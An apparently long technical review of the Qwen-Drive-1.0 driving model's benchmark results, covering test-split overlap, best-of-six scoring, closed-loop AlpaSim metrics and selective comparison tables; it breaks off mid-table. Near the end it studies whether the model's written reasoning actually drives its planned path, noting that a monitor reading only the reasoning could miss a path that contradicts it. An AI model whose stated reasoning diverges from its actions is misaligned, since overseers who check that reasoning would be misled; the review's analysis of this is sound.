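The card doesn't name the split, but other evidence suggests it is the test split. *DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists the score beside those of other models, several of which match the Qwen team's test figures. AutoVLA, for example, scores 7.557 in one table and 7.56 in the other. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* also lists the larger DriveMA-4B's score of 8.079 among results on the hidden test set.

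That paper, from October 2026, collects the best published test scores. These are its top nine, including its own new result:

| Method | Test RFS |
|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 with adaptive guidance | 8.135 |
| DriveMA-4B | 8.079 |
| NTR (several models combined) | 8.046 |
| RAP | 8.043 |
| Poutine | 7.986 |
| SUV | 7.94 |
| Qwen-Drive-1.0-RL | 7.91 |
| IRL-VLA | 7.89 |
| MindVLA-U1 | 7.87 |

Qwen-Drive ranks seventh on the list, which covers only methods with published results. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is holding no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open to new entries.

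Some omissions from the Qwen team's test table are hard to explain. The team includes RAP in its validation table, where its score of 7.91 is just below the SFT planner's 7.95, but leaves it out of the test table, where RAP would have been ahead. The team takes the human reference score of 8.13 from the Poutine paper but omits Poutine's own test score. The test table also omits DriveMA, which came out in May 2026, although it includes MindVLA-U1 from the same month. The team's claim to the highest test score "among the compared methods" is accurate but depends on which methods it compared.

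DriveMA is the most useful comparison because it is also built on Qwen3.5. Zheng and colleagues used 77,000 planning samples from Waymo, against Qwen-Drive's 557,000, and applied reinforcement learning to the same 479 rated scenes. Their model takes only the current images from the three front cameras as input. Before reinforcement learning, DriveMA-2B scored 7.893 and Qwen-Drive scored 7.78, so DriveMA-2B already had most of its final lead of 0.15.

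One possible reason for DriveMA's higher score is that Zheng and colleagues trained all of its weights for planning, including those of the vision encoder. The Qwen team kept the VLM frozen while training the planner, so the VLM couldn't adapt to the task. Training all the weights may also have reduced DriveMA's general ability.

A planner trained on human ratings can stay close to sensible paths without a reward for distance, at least when it is also penalized for moving too far from the original model. In one version of DriveMA, Zheng and colleagues rewarded the path with RFS alone, and the average distance error still fell from 2.774 to 2.627 metres. Their training included that penalty, which Qwen's loss doesn't have.

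The leading entry uses NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 with its weights frozen. Its developers converted Waymo's images to suit the model and added a small controller that adjusts how strongly the model's written reasoning affects the planned path. On 358 validation scenes, Alpamayo scored 8.24 without the controller and 8.30 with it, so nearly all of the score came from the model itself.

### The overlap in NVIDIA's test

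For PAI-AV, each model produces six plans per scene. The team reports the average ADE of the six and the minADE, which is the error of the plan closest to the recording.

The standard test has 644 examples, some of which overlap with NVIDIA's public training data. The team attributes this to "official construction", meaning that the overlap comes from how the official split was set up, not from the team's own sampling. A planner trained on all the public data is therefore trained on part of the test, and it can do well on those scenes by memorizing the recorded path. The team doesn't say how many examples are affected.

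For a cleaner comparison, the team selected 700 frames from clips outside the training data and ran all the models on both sets. Two of the competing models, DriveWAM and SimWAM, also learn to predict how a scene will develop.

| Planner | Standard split, average at 5 s (m) | Clean subset, average at 3 s (m) | Clean subset, best of six at 3 s (m) | Clean subset, average at 5 s (m) | Clean subset, best of six at 5 s (m) |
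|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | 1.13 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.05 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 1.06 | 0.49 |
| DriveWAM | – | 0.69 | 0.38 | – | – |
| SimWAM | – | 0.43 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Qwen-Drive SFT | 1.07 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| Qwen-Drive RL | 1.11 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 1.15 |

At five seconds, the SFT planner's error is 2 centimetres larger than Alpamayo-1.5's on the standard split and 17 centimetres larger on the clean subset. Qwen-Drive's error is 15% higher on the clean subset than on the standard split, while Alpamayo-1.5's is 1% higher, which suggests that the overlap helped Qwen-Drive.

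There are two reasons for caution. Alpamayo-R1's error is also 8% higher on the clean subset, so the new frames may be harder for some models. The clean subset also may not be new to Alpamayo-1.5. It doesn't overlap with the public data, but NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-1.5 on 80,000 hours of driving, and the Qwen team doesn't say whether those hours include the held-out clips.

The model card on Hugging Face gives only the results from the standard split. It doesn't mention the overlap or report minADE. At three seconds, it lists 0.37 metres for Qwen-Drive and 0.35 for Alpamayo-1.5, so someone who reads only the card would conclude that the two plan about equally well.

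Reinforcement learning made the planner slightly worse on PAI-AV, increasing its distance from the recorded path by 4 to 5 centimetres on the clean subset. This is surprising because the PAI-AV reward in Stage 4 depended only on that distance. Training on the NAVSIM and Waymo rewards may have caused the decline. If so, the datasets interfere with each other more than the team concluded from its NAVSIM scores. The team describes the decline as a modest trade-off for better results elsewhere.

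### Six plans that are nearly the same

The difference between the average error and the best error indicates how varied the six plans are. Suppose a van blocks half the street, a cyclist is approaching, and the driver in the recording waits. If three plans have the car wait and three have it go ahead, the average error is large, but the best plan is close to the recording. If all six have it wait, with small differences in where it stops, the best error is only slightly smaller than the average.

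Qwen-Drive's plans are mostly of the second kind. At three seconds on the clean subset, the SFT planner's best plan has an error of 0.39 metres, only 7% below its average of 0.42. Alpamayo-1.5's best plan has an error of 0.17 metres, 53% below its average of 0.36.

This is disappointing for a flow-matching planner, because different noise could have led to different choices but usually leads to almost the same path. The difference is about as small when the planner receives no reasoning text, so the main cause can't be a shared text that commits all six plans to one decision.

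The team suggests that the amount of training data may explain part of the gap with Alpamayo-1.5. NVIDIA trained that model on 80,000 hours of driving and 3 million reasoning texts. The PAI-AV clips that Qwen-Drive learned from total about 900 hours, and the team used only a few frames from each. More data may well make plans more accurate, but it's less clear that it makes them more varied. DriveWAM's plans vary widely and SimWAM's plans hardly vary, even though both models learn to predict the future scene.

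Variety isn't always useful. An empty road may have only one sensible path, in which case the six plans should be similar. Even in a complicated scene, having a good plan among the six helps only if the car can identify it. But Alpamayo-1.5 also has the lower average error, so its variety doesn't seem to make its typical plan worse.

NVIDIA has since released a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, and reports a best-of-six error of 0.911 metres for it on 1,434 difficult PAI-AV scenes. That test covers 6.4 seconds, so the figure can't be compared with those in the table.

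### Where the NAVSIM gain came from

The NAVSIM test has 12,146 scenes, according to *WTR-Drive* (2026), another paper that uses it. The table gives the planners' results with and without a choice among six plans.

| Planner | No collision | Driveable area | Progress | Time to collision | Comfort | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 98.4 | 96.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 | 100.0 | 88.2 |
| SFT, best of six | 98.7 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 95.5 | 100.0 | 89.3 |
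| RL | 98.6 | 98.2 | 84.8 | 95.9 | 100.0 | 90.7 |
| RL, best of six | 98.8 | 98.4 | 85.5 | 96.5 | 100.0 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score by 2.5 points. The progress subscore rose by 2.4 points, but leaving the driveable area less often probably contributed more. The share of scenes in which the car left that area fell from 3.4% to 1.8%, or from about 410 scenes to about 220. These scenes score zero, while a typical successful scene scores around 0.9. Correcting 1.6% of the scenes would therefore add about 1.4 points, more than half of the total gain.

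### Why a car couldn't pick the best of six

To get 91.4, the team generated six plans for each scene, calculated the PDMS of each and kept the highest. Other teams report results this way too. But the scorer uses information a moving car doesn't have. It checks each plan against what the other road users did in the following four seconds, whereas a car approaching the cyclist must choose a plan before he keeps going, stops or turns. The scorer also uses labelled positions and an accurate map instead of the estimates a car has to rely on.

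The same is true of minADE, where the choice requires the recording of what the driver went on to do.

The team treats the higher score as a sign of what better selection could achieve. A car could use a selector that estimates the quality of each plan from the camera images. *GGDriver* (2026) describes a planner of this type that generates 64 candidate paths and scores them with a trained network. That network can choose wrongly, whereas the 91.4 is calculated using the best plan every time.

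Perfectly selecting the best of six plans would gain Qwen-Drive only 0.7 points, and a likely reason is that the plans are too similar. It reduces the share of scenes in which the RL planner leaves the road only from 1.8% to 1.6%. Leaving the road scores zero, so any plan that stayed on the road and avoided a collision would have been selected instead. In roughly nine out of ten of these scenes, all six plans must therefore have left the road or collided. A selector can't fix that unless the planner first produces more varied plans.

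### Other NAVSIM results from 2026

The RL planner's 90.7 is the highest single-plan score in the team's table, but other 2026 papers contain higher ones. Besides DrivoR's 93.7, Zheng and colleagues list 93.8 for RAP, 91.2 for both DriveMA-4B and DiffusionDriveV2, and 90.8 for ReCogDrive. The Qwen team lists 89.6 for ReCogDrive, perhaps because the two papers used different versions. RAP and DrivoR would still score higher than Qwen-Drive even if it always picked its best plan.

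The team also says that its SFT planner outscores the models in its comparison table that learned only by imitation, including DiffusionDrive at 88.1. The table omits SimWAM, although the team included it in its PAI-AV and AlpaSim tests and several team members helped develop it. Qwen-Drive's model card lists SimWAM at 90.3 from imitation alone, 2.1 points above the SFT planner.

These comparisons don't account for how much each model has to do. According to the card, SimWAM's and AutoVLA's developers trained a separate model for each dataset. Zheng and colleagues also used a different training set and output format for each benchmark. Qwen-Drive handles all the benchmarks with one planner, and its VLM can still answer general questions.

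All of these scores are for the first version of the benchmark. Version 2 has an extended score that counts lane keeping and also drops to zero if the car runs a red light or drives in the wrong direction. These additions cover some of the faults that Zhu and colleagues found PDMS missed. According to *GGDriver*, version 2 also has a second stage in which other road users react. The Qwen team reports results only for version 1.1.

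### More NVIDIA data, and data from other sources

To test the effect of more data, the team trained the planner on five sets of 170,000 to 1.38 million samples, all from PAI-AV. On the standard split, the average error over five seconds fell from 1.34 to 1.05 metres, and the average error at the last waypoint fell from 4.18 to 3.24 metres. Both errors fell with every increase in data and showed no sign of levelling off.

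The standard split overlaps with the training data, so a larger training set could also contain more of the test scenes. The team found the same trend on the clean subset, so the overlap can't fully explain it. The team doesn't say whether the larger sets contained more clips or more frames from the same clips, which matters to anyone planning to collect data because new clips add more variety than extra frames.

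The error fell steadily but slowly as the data grew, by 22% for an eightfold increase, or about 8% for each doubling. NVIDIA's 80,000 hours are about 90 times the 900 hours in Qwen-Drive's PAI-AV clips. If the trend continued that far, the SFT planner's error on the clean subset would fall from 1.23 to roughly 0.73 metres. Alpamayo-1.5, which had that much data, has an error of 1.06 metres. The two models differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that the gains would shrink well before 80,000 hours.

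The experiment also gives a rough check on whether mixing datasets helps. The planner trained only on PAI-AV reached 1.05 metres on the standard split. The SFT planner, trained on the same amount of PAI-AV data plus about 1.4 million samples from other sources, reached 1.07. The results on Waymo's validation split were similarly close, with 7.96 for a planner trained only on Waymo data and 7.95 for the SFT planner.

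The training schedules may have differed, so these aren't controlled comparisons. Still, they give no sign that driving data from one source improves the planner on another. The mixture's advantage seems to be that a single planner can work on several datasets with almost no loss in performance on each.

### Whether 3D training improved the planner

That 7.96 comes from the team's comparison of three frozen VLMs. The original VLM scored 7.88, the one with text training scored 7.91, and the one with both text and 3D training scored 7.96. This order fits with each kind of training helping, but the differences are tiny. The 3D training is associated with a gain of 0.05, or about 24 rating points in total if all 479 validation scenes counted equally. Four scenes rising from the minimum score of 4 to a perfect 10 would produce that gain. Training the same planner again with different random numbers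 could easily change the results in a few scenes.

The team reports one planner for each VLM and no repeated runs, so how much the scores vary by chance is unknown. It also tested these planners only on Waymo's validation split. The 3D training might matter more in scenes where the car must judge a narrow gap, such as the space between the van and the cyclist, but the team doesn't break the scores down by type of scene.

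## Driving results in closed-loop simulation

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, is the only closed-loop test among the Qwen team's four planning benchmarks. Qwen-Drive and competing models rank quite differently on it than on recorded drives.

### How AlpaSim renders views that no camera recorded

A recording contains pictures only from where the car went. If the planner steers half a metre further left, the simulator needs pictures from that position. AlpaSim gets them from NuRec, NVIDIA's software for turning recorded drives into 3D scenes. According to Rubloff's *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES*, NuRec uses a variant of Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of soft-edged, coloured blobs in space. The software adjusts the blobs until pictures rendered from the recorded camera positions match the originals. It can then render them from other positions.

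*Argus* (2026), a paper on another driving model, describes how AlpaSim runs in NVIDIA's 2026 competition. The car follows the recording for 1.7 seconds. The model then supplies a plan ten times a second, and AlpaSim's own controller moves the car. The other road users repeat their recorded motion. Scenes like those in the Qwen team's test last about 20 seconds. The Qwen team ran the simulator itself, so some of its settings may differ from the competition's.

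Small errors can grow over those 20 seconds. Suppose a planner sends the car one degree too far left at 10 m/s. After five seconds the car is 0.9 metres off course, and an open-loop test would record that error and stop. After 20 seconds the car would be 3.5 metres off, about the width of a lane, unless the planner steers back. To steer back, it has to plan from pictures unlike those in recorded drives, and a bad plan takes the car further off course.

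A planner can learn to recover by training on its own simulated driving. Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) describe a system from the team that won one of the competition's two tracks in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*. After they added 11,114 of the system's own simulated drives to its training data and made some other training changes, the number of test scenes with an at-fault collision or a road exit fell from 58 to 45, out of 3,625. Qwen-Drive's planner did not train on its own simulated driving. Its reinforcement learning scored single plans that started from recorded positions.

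### What the scores count

The team tested the planners in 916 scenarios reconstructed from NVIDIA's PAI-AV recordings. It doesn't say whether the planner had trained on any of the same clips. It reports these measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Close encounters, all events | How often the car and another road user come too close, whoever caused it |
| Close encounters, at fault | The same, without events that the car didn't cause |
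| Off-road rate | How often the car leaves the road |
| Progress | How much of the scenario the car completes |
| AlpaSim score | Average distance driven between events, in an all-event and an at-fault version |

*Qwen-Drive-1.0* doesn't define what distance counts as too close, but other papers give more detail on AlpaSim's rules. Kim and colleagues explain that AlpaSim counts impacts to the front and sides as the car's fault, but not impacts from behind. This is a crude way to assign blame, since a car is at fault if someone runs a red light and hits its door, but not if it brakes for no reason and is hit from behind.

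*Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (Cho, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures progress as the distance reached along the recorded path, divided by the path's length. Scoring stops when the car first collides, leaves the road or is 4 metres from the recorded path. If the Qwen team used the same rule, a low progress figure could result from an early failure as well as from slow driving.

The team gives no unit for the AlpaSim score, but kilometres fit the numbers. A 20-second scenario at 10 m/s covers 200 metres, and the RL planner completes 48% of that on average, or 96 metres. It has an at-fault encounter in 11% of scenarios and leaves the road in 12%, or 0.23 events per scenario. Dividing 96 metres by 0.23 gives 417 metres, or 0.42 km, compared with the published at-fault score of 0.37. The same calculation comes within about 13% of each of the twelve scores in the team's table. It also shows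 that road exits count in both versions of the score.

A score of 0.37 therefore means an event roughly every 370 metres. NVIDIA's model card *Alpamayo R1 10B* describes the evaluation scenes as rare and difficult, with cut-ins, pedestrian crossings and bad weather, so this is not a rate for ordinary driving. Even so, a car on the road would need to go much farther between events.

### What reinforcement learning changed

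The table lists the models by their at-fault score. The parameter counts leave out the language models' token embeddings.

| Model | Parameters | Close encounters, all | Close encounters, at fault | Off-road | Progress | Score, all events | Score, at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | 9.8 billion | 19% | 6% | 17% | 67% | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| DriveWAM | 15.0 billion | 56% | 5% | 8% | 35% | 0.10 | 0.53 |
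| Alpamayo-1.5 | 9.8 billion | 37% | 11% | 16% | 59% | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-Drive RL | 5.0 billion | 41% | 11% | 12% | 48% | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| SimWAM | 6.0 billion | 35% | 22% | 19% | 62% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-Drive SFT | 5.0 billion | 38% | 12% | 24% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.27 |

After reinforcement learning, the car leaves the road in about 110 scenarios instead of 220. This is the clearest gain, and it is far too large to be due to chance. The fall in at-fault encounters from 12% to 11% (only about nine scenarios) and the rise in all encounters from 38% to 41% could both easily be due to chance.

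The at-fault score rose from 0.27 to 0.37 because at-fault events and road exits together fell by 36%, while progress fell by only 11%. The all-event score stayed at 0.16 because it also counts the many encounters that weren't the car's fault. Total events therefore fell by only 15%, and the loss of progress cancelled most of that gain.

The team describes the result as safer but more conservative driving. On NAVSIM, the same training had raised progress. The difference may arise because the planner receives the car's past path as an input. If the car slows down, the next input shows a slower car, and a planner that tends to continue past motion will stay slow. This effect can't appear on NAVSIM, because every plan there starts from the speed of a human driver. The team doesn't test any explanation for the lost progress.

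The planner can handle some changing situations well. In one illustrated drive, it follows another vehicle through a green light and later stops when a signal turns red. In another, it follows a slow vehicle, turns right and shifts sideways as someone overtakes.

Qwen-Drive is the smallest model in the table, and its RL version leaves the road less often than either Alpamayo model, but three models have a higher at-fault score. The model card on Hugging Face shows only one of those three, because its table leaves out Alpamayo-R1 and DriveWAM. That table also omits progress figures, and the card describes the effect of reinforcement learning as "comprehensive gains" in preference alignment and closed-loop safety.

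### How standing still can raise the score

DriveWAM has the second-highest at-fault score and the lowest all-event score. The team found that it often stays still or moves forward only briefly. SimWAM, by contrast, keeps accelerating and brakes too little for whatever is in front of it.

The effect on the score is easiest to see with 100 scenarios of 200 metres each:

| | DriveWAM | SimWAM |
|---|---|---|
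| Distance driven | 7.0 km | 12.4 km |
| At-fault encounters and road exits | 5 + 8 = 13 | 22 + 19 = 41 |
| Distance per at-fault event | 0.54 km | 0.30 km |
| All encounters and road exits | 56 + 8 = 64 | 35 + 19 = 54 |
| Distance per event of any kind | 0.11 km | 0.23 km |

DriveWAM drives 44% less distance than SimWAM but gets a better at-fault score because it has 68% fewer at-fault events. The flaw in this score is that a car can do well while barely moving. A car that crept forward 10 metres in each of the 100 scenarios and caused one at-fault event would score 1.0, well above every model in the team's table.

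The all-event score penalises standing still, which the at-fault score does not, but it exaggerates the risk of being too slow. A replayed vehicle follows its recorded path even if the simulated car has stopped in the way, whereas a human driver would usually brake. Subtracting the at-fault encounters from the total shows how often this kind of event may occur. The remainder is 13% for Alpamayo-R1 and SimWAM, which make the most progress, 26% for Alpamayo-1.5 and Qwen-Drive SFT, 30% for Qwen-Drive RL and 51% for DriveWAM. Apart from ties, it rises as progress falls, though this could be partly because encounters cut progress short, if they end the scenario.

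The 2026 competition instead gives a scene zero after an at-fault collision or a road exit, and otherwise scores it by the car's progress. A model that averages 35% progress could therefore score no more than about 0.35, however few collisions or road exits it caused. Shu and colleagues report both kinds of measure for a version of their system with only basic safeguards, such as keeping a stationary car where it is until the vehicle ahead has moved away. The added caution raised the distance per incident from 0.79 to 0.91 km but lowered the mean scene score from 0.936 to 0.924.

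### Why the ranking differs from the one on recorded drives

Alpamayo-1.5, the newer of the two 9.8-billion-parameter NVIDIA models, had a smaller error than Alpamayo-R1 on the recorded PAI-AV drives. In the team's AlpaSim run, however, Alpamayo-R1 had about half as many close encounters and a higher score.

Across all six models, the ranking by recorded-drive error at three seconds is almost unrelated to the ranking by at-fault score. The rank correlation is 0.09, where 1 would mean that models with smaller errors always scored higher. The main reason is DriveWAM, which has by far the largest error but the second-best score.

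The correlation with the all-event score is 0.84. Six models are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but there is a plausible explanation. When the other traffic replays a recording, the safest place to be at each moment is where the human driver was, because everyone else's movements fitted around that car. The all-event score therefore partly rewards imitation, as the recorded-drive error does, so it is a less independent check than a closed-loop test might seem to be.

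### Other published AlpaSim results

The Qwen team ran all the models in its table itself, and nobody else seems to have published AlpaSim results for Qwen-Drive. Others have published several for Alpamayo. Cho and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested both versions on 913 AlpaSim scenes, along with the larger Alpamayo 2 Super and their own model, GroundAct.

| Model | Parameters | Progress | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
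|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 | 10 billion | 68.2% | 15.6% | 18.9% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 10 billion | 68.2% | 16.6% | 15.5% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 71.3% | 8.4% | 14.7% |
| GroundAct | 3.9 billion | 75.2% | 10.5% | 15.3% |

Alpamayo-R1 and its successor score nearly the same here, at about 0.4 each by the rough formula for the AlpaSim score. Alpamayo-R1's large lead in the Qwen team's run may therefore come from the set-up.

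The two runs also differ in a puzzling way. Near misses should be at least as common as collisions, yet the Qwen team's at-fault encounter rates for the two models, 6% and 11%, are lower than the collision rates in Cho and colleagues' run. The cameras may be part of the reason. Cho and colleagues gave every model only the front wide-angle view, but Alpamayo-1.5 can use up to four cameras, according to *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), which treats the model with one, two and four cameras as three separate policies. The Qwen team doesn't say how many cameras it used.

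NVIDIA also reports a higher score for Alpamayo-R1 than the Qwen team does. The model card gives an AlpaSim score of 0.73 ± 0.01 on 910 scenarios. Even if that is the at-fault score, it is about a quarter higher than the 0.58 in the Qwen team's table.

The off-road rate is more consistent. For Alpamayo-1.5, it is 16% in the Qwen team's run, 15.5% in the one by Cho and colleagues, and 16% (15 of 94 scenes) in a small test described in *SIMFORGE D1.5*. The developers of that test warn that with one run per scene, differences between models' overall scores can be too noisy to rank them. The Qwen team doesn't say how many times it ran each scenario. Its finding that reinforcement learning halved the road exits therefore looks more dependable than the exact order of the scores.

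### Whether the timing of the images explains the gap

The team suggests that one reason Qwen-Drive trails Alpamayo-1.5 is the wider spacing of its input images. Qwen-Drive uses four images taken half a second apart, covering 1.5 seconds, while Alpamayo-1.5 uses closely spaced images covering 0.4 seconds. AlpaSim requires new plans at short intervals, so a model that detects recent changes sooner should have an advantage.

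Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed when the one in front starts braking at 6 m/s². After 0.2 seconds, the gap has shrunk by 12 centimetres, 9 of them in the last 0.1 seconds, and is closing at 1.2 m/s. Comparing the latest image with one taken 0.1 seconds earlier gives an estimate of 0.9 m/s, while comparing it with one taken 0.5 seconds earlier gives only 0.24 m/s. Qwen-Drive also receives its earlier images at lower resolution, which makes the comparison harder. But a few centimetres are difficult to see in any camera image, so the advantage of closely spaced images is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

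The results only partly fit this explanation. Qwen-Drive RL has the same at-fault encounter rate as Alpamayo-1.5, although a planner that reacts late to braking should run into more cars. It also leaves the road less often but makes less progress. Slow reactions could explain the lower progress if the planner responds late when the car ahead pulls away.

Evidence from other models is mixed. Cho and colleagues tested five models with 0.6 to 3.9 billion parameters, all using images a tenth of a second apart, which covered 60% to 75% of the route, so a small model doesn't have to be slow. However, all five also trained on PAI-AV, the source of the simulated scenes, while half of Qwen-Drive's planning samples came from other datasets. The system built by Shu and colleagues sees only two images, a second apart, but still reached a mean scene score of 0.976 on the competition's hidden test. Its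 scenes were only five seconds long and it replanned every half second, so it had less need for quick reactions.

A direct test would be to train two Planning Experts on the same PAI-AV drives with the same number of images, spaced 0.1 seconds apart for one and 0.5 seconds apart for the other, and run both through the 916 scenarios several times. For a fair comparison, the VLM's training would also need to change, because it learned from planning examples with half-second spacing. The released weights allow a first check without retraining, which is to make both Qwen-Drive and Alpamayo-1.5 replan less often. If the spacing is the problem, this should narrow the gap between them.

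## Whether the written reasoning determines the planned path

Before planning a path, Qwen-Drive can write a sentence such as "Stop for the stop sign at the intersection." The Planning Expert then generates a path, which may well end at the stop line. But the path may end there because of the sign in the camera images rather than the sentence, in which case a sentence about something else would have led to the same path.

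An engineer investigating a bad manoeuvre needs to know whether correcting the written reasoning would also correct the driving. A monitor that checks only the reasoning would miss the problem if the model wrote "slow down for the cyclist" but planned a path that accelerates.

### The sentence is one input among several

The planner attends to the VLM's stored keys and values for the whole prompt, including the images, the past path and the sentence. The images take up roughly 4,300 tokens and a short sentence perhaps ten. If the planner weighted all tokens equally, the sentence would get about 0.2% of its attention. Training can raise that share a great deal, but nothing in the training requires the path to agree with the text.

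In Stage 3, the loss scores only the path, and about three quarters of the samples have no reasoning, so the planner had to learn to plan without it. Using the text could still lower the loss on the remaining samples, because another Qwen model wrote those explanations knowing which manoeuvre the driver went on to make. A sentence could therefore settle whether the car would wait behind a van or pass it. On the road, the VLM has to write its sentence without that knowledge and is often wrong.

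Stage 4 may even train the planner to ignore the text. If the VLM writes "continue through the gap" when a cyclist is already in it, a path that waits earns a higher reward than one that follows the text, so the update makes waiting more likely. The VLM stays frozen, so the update can't correct the sentence. The planned path becomes safer for the cyclist, but the text becomes a worse guide to what the car will do.

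### Scores with and without reasoning

The Qwen team ran the SFT planner both ways. Higher is better for PDMS and RFS, and lower is better for the distance errors.

| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, PDMS | 87.8 | 88.2 |
| NAVSIM, PDMS, best of six | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| Waymo validation, RFS | 7.95 | 7.95 |
| Waymo test, RFS | 7.76 | 7.78 |
| Waymo test, ADE at 5 s | 2.66 m | 2.65 m |
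| PAI-AV clean subset, average ADE at 3 s | 0.43 m | 0.42 m |
| PAI-AV clean subset, average ADE at 5 s | 1.24 m | 1.23 m |
| PAI-AV standard split, best of six at 5 s | 0.96 m | 0.97 m |

The NAVSIM gain is the largest, but it could come from very few scenes. With reasoning, the no-collision and driveable-area subscores each rise by 0.2 points, equivalent to about 24 of the 12,146 scenes. Raising about 50 scenes from zero to a typical score of 0.9 would alone add nearly 0.4 points to the overall score.

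*Qwen-Drive-1.0* concludes that the text gives the planner useful context, and notes that only 78,000 NAVSIM training samples included written reasoning. Both scores come from the same trained planner, so differences between training runs can't explain the gain. The random starting numbers might explain it, and the paper reports no repeated runs. It also reports no results without reasoning for the RL planner or for AlpaSim, so the effect of reasoning on closed-loop driving is unknown.

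These averages show whether the text helps, which is different from whether the path follows the text. A sentence could move many paths by a metre and leave the average unchanged if it improved half of them and made the other half equally worse.

The PAI-AV errors limit how much removing the sentence can have changed the planned paths. One path is 1.24 metres from the recording on average and the other 1.23, so the two can't be more than 2.47 metres apart on average. By comparison, a car travelling at 36 km/h that brakes steadily to a stop over five seconds is on average 8.6 metres from where it would have been at constant speed. Removing the sentence therefore can't have changed most plans by that much. But a planner whose path barely changes when it loses a sentence that agrees with the images might still follow one that contradicts them.

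### What the team concedes

The team acknowledges that the planned path doesn't always follow the text, but doesn't say how often. In its published examples, the two match: the car slows for an animal crossing the road, keeps to a right-turn-only lane and moves aside to pass a stopped vehicle. This is weak evidence that the text affects the path, because the VLM and the planner use the same images and would often agree even if the planner didn't use the text.

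The model can also pick the wrong cause in its reasoning. In the team's example, a red light 20 metres ahead calls for gentle braking, while a child who emerges 5 metres ahead calls for an immediate response. When such causes occur together, the model does not reliably identify which one should determine the car's response, or how soon the car should respond. Even if the general trend is right, the car's movement over the next second or two may not reflect the immediate cause given in the text.

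Suppose a car is travelling at 18 km/h, with a child 5 metres ahead and a red light 20 metres ahead. Stopping before the light takes a deceleration of about 0.6 m/s², while stopping before the child takes 2.5 m/s². If the VLM writes "stop for the red light" and the planner brakes just hard enough for the light, the car is still doing about 16 km/h when it reaches the child. The text and path agree in this case, so a high rate of agreement is only desirable if the reasoning is also right.

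The team's third admission is that part of the gain in the scores may come from extra internal information that the model adds to the planner's input by writing the text. As the VLM writes each word, it processes the scene further and stores new keys and values, which the planner uses. The ones for "stop" might encode how far away the stop line is, although the word itself doesn't include that distance. The text could therefore improve a plan without its meaning playing any part.

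### Whether a new instruction changes the drive

*Language2Drive*, a benchmark by You, Fan and colleagues (October 2026), tests a related kind of control. It gives a driving model two different instructions in the same scene, such as turning left or going straight at a junction where both are safe, and keeps the car's history and the random seed the same. A model that always turns left would complete half of the individual requests but none of the pairs.

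In CARLA, a driving simulator with synthetic graphics, the researchers tested 64 pairs of instructions, each in three wordings. Across the six main systems, 93.2% of the successful drives came from pairs in which the other drive failed. In AlpaSim, using scenes reconstructed from real drives, Alpamayo-1.5 had no collisions or road exits and followed the reference route almost perfectly, but it didn't succeed at both instructions in any of the 30 pairs. In CARLA, it succeeded at both in two of 192 pairs. In one of those, it passed a slow vehicle when told to pass and stayed behind when told to follow.

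The 93.2% mostly reflects how rarely the systems completed any request. The six systems completed only 118 of 2,304 requests. At such low success rates, about 91% of successes would be unpaired even if success on one instruction were independent of success on the other.

The researchers also tested Qwen-Drive, and it completed no pairs in any setting.

| Setting | Individual requests completed | Pairs completed |
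|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 7 of 384 | 0 of 192 |
| Reconstructed scenes in AlpaSim | 0 of 60 | 0 of 30 |
| NAVSIM, planned paths only | 0 of 304 | 0 of 152 |
| Waymo, planned paths only, SFT | 166 of 482 | 0 of 241 |
| Waymo, planned paths only, RL | 169 of 482 | 0 of 241 |

The CARLA result is weak evidence about the effect of language, because Qwen-Drive had trained on real roads and drove poorly on CARLA's synthetic ones. The Waymo result is much stronger evidence. Its scenes come from a dataset the planner was trained on, no controller can add errors when carrying out the plan, and the instructions only concern speed or whether to stop. The SFT planner satisfied exactly one of the two instructions in 166 of the 241 pairs and never satisfied both. If the two outcomes were independent and had the same success rate, it would be expected to satisfy both in about 29 pairs.

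The planned paths barely moved when the instruction changed. On a larger set of 441 Waymo pairs, the reference paths for the two instructions were 3.96 metres apart on average. For the four models tested, including both versions of Qwen-Drive, the average gap between the two planned paths was 0.18 to 0.36 metres.

Qwen-Drive's planner had little training in following written requests. It learned from navigation commands such as GO STRAIGHT, and its training data contained one recorded path per scene, so it rarely had to choose between two good paths based on a sentence. In the NAVSIM test, the researchers also kept its separate command input at neutral or straight regardless of the written instruction. The results show that written requests hardly affect the released model's path, but leave open whether further training could change this. SimLingo, whose developers trained it on alternative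 instructions for the same scene, completed pairs in both CARLA and the reconstructed scenes.

### A passenger's instruction and the model's own reasoning

Following a passenger's instructions is a separate ability from following the model's own written reasoning. A passenger may ask for something the car wouldn't otherwise do, while the written reasoning usually describes what the model was going to do anyway.

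In two Alpamayo-1.5 drives that You and colleagues describe, the model's written reasoning contradicted its instruction. The car's path matched the reasoning in the first drive and the instruction in the second. In the first, the instruction was to stay behind a slow truck, but the model wrote that it was completing a pass, and the car passed the truck. In the second, the instruction was to keep to the current lane, and the car did so even though the model described a lane change.

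When Qwen-Drive fails to follow a passenger's request, the VLM might have left the request out of its reasoning, or it might have included the request without any effect on the planner's path. The benchmark scores only the path, so the score doesn't show which happened.

### Experiments that change the reasoning itself

Researchers can test whether a model's path depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning and having the model plan again for the same scene. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to four driving models: Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo-1.5, AutoVLA and ORION.

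| Edit | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
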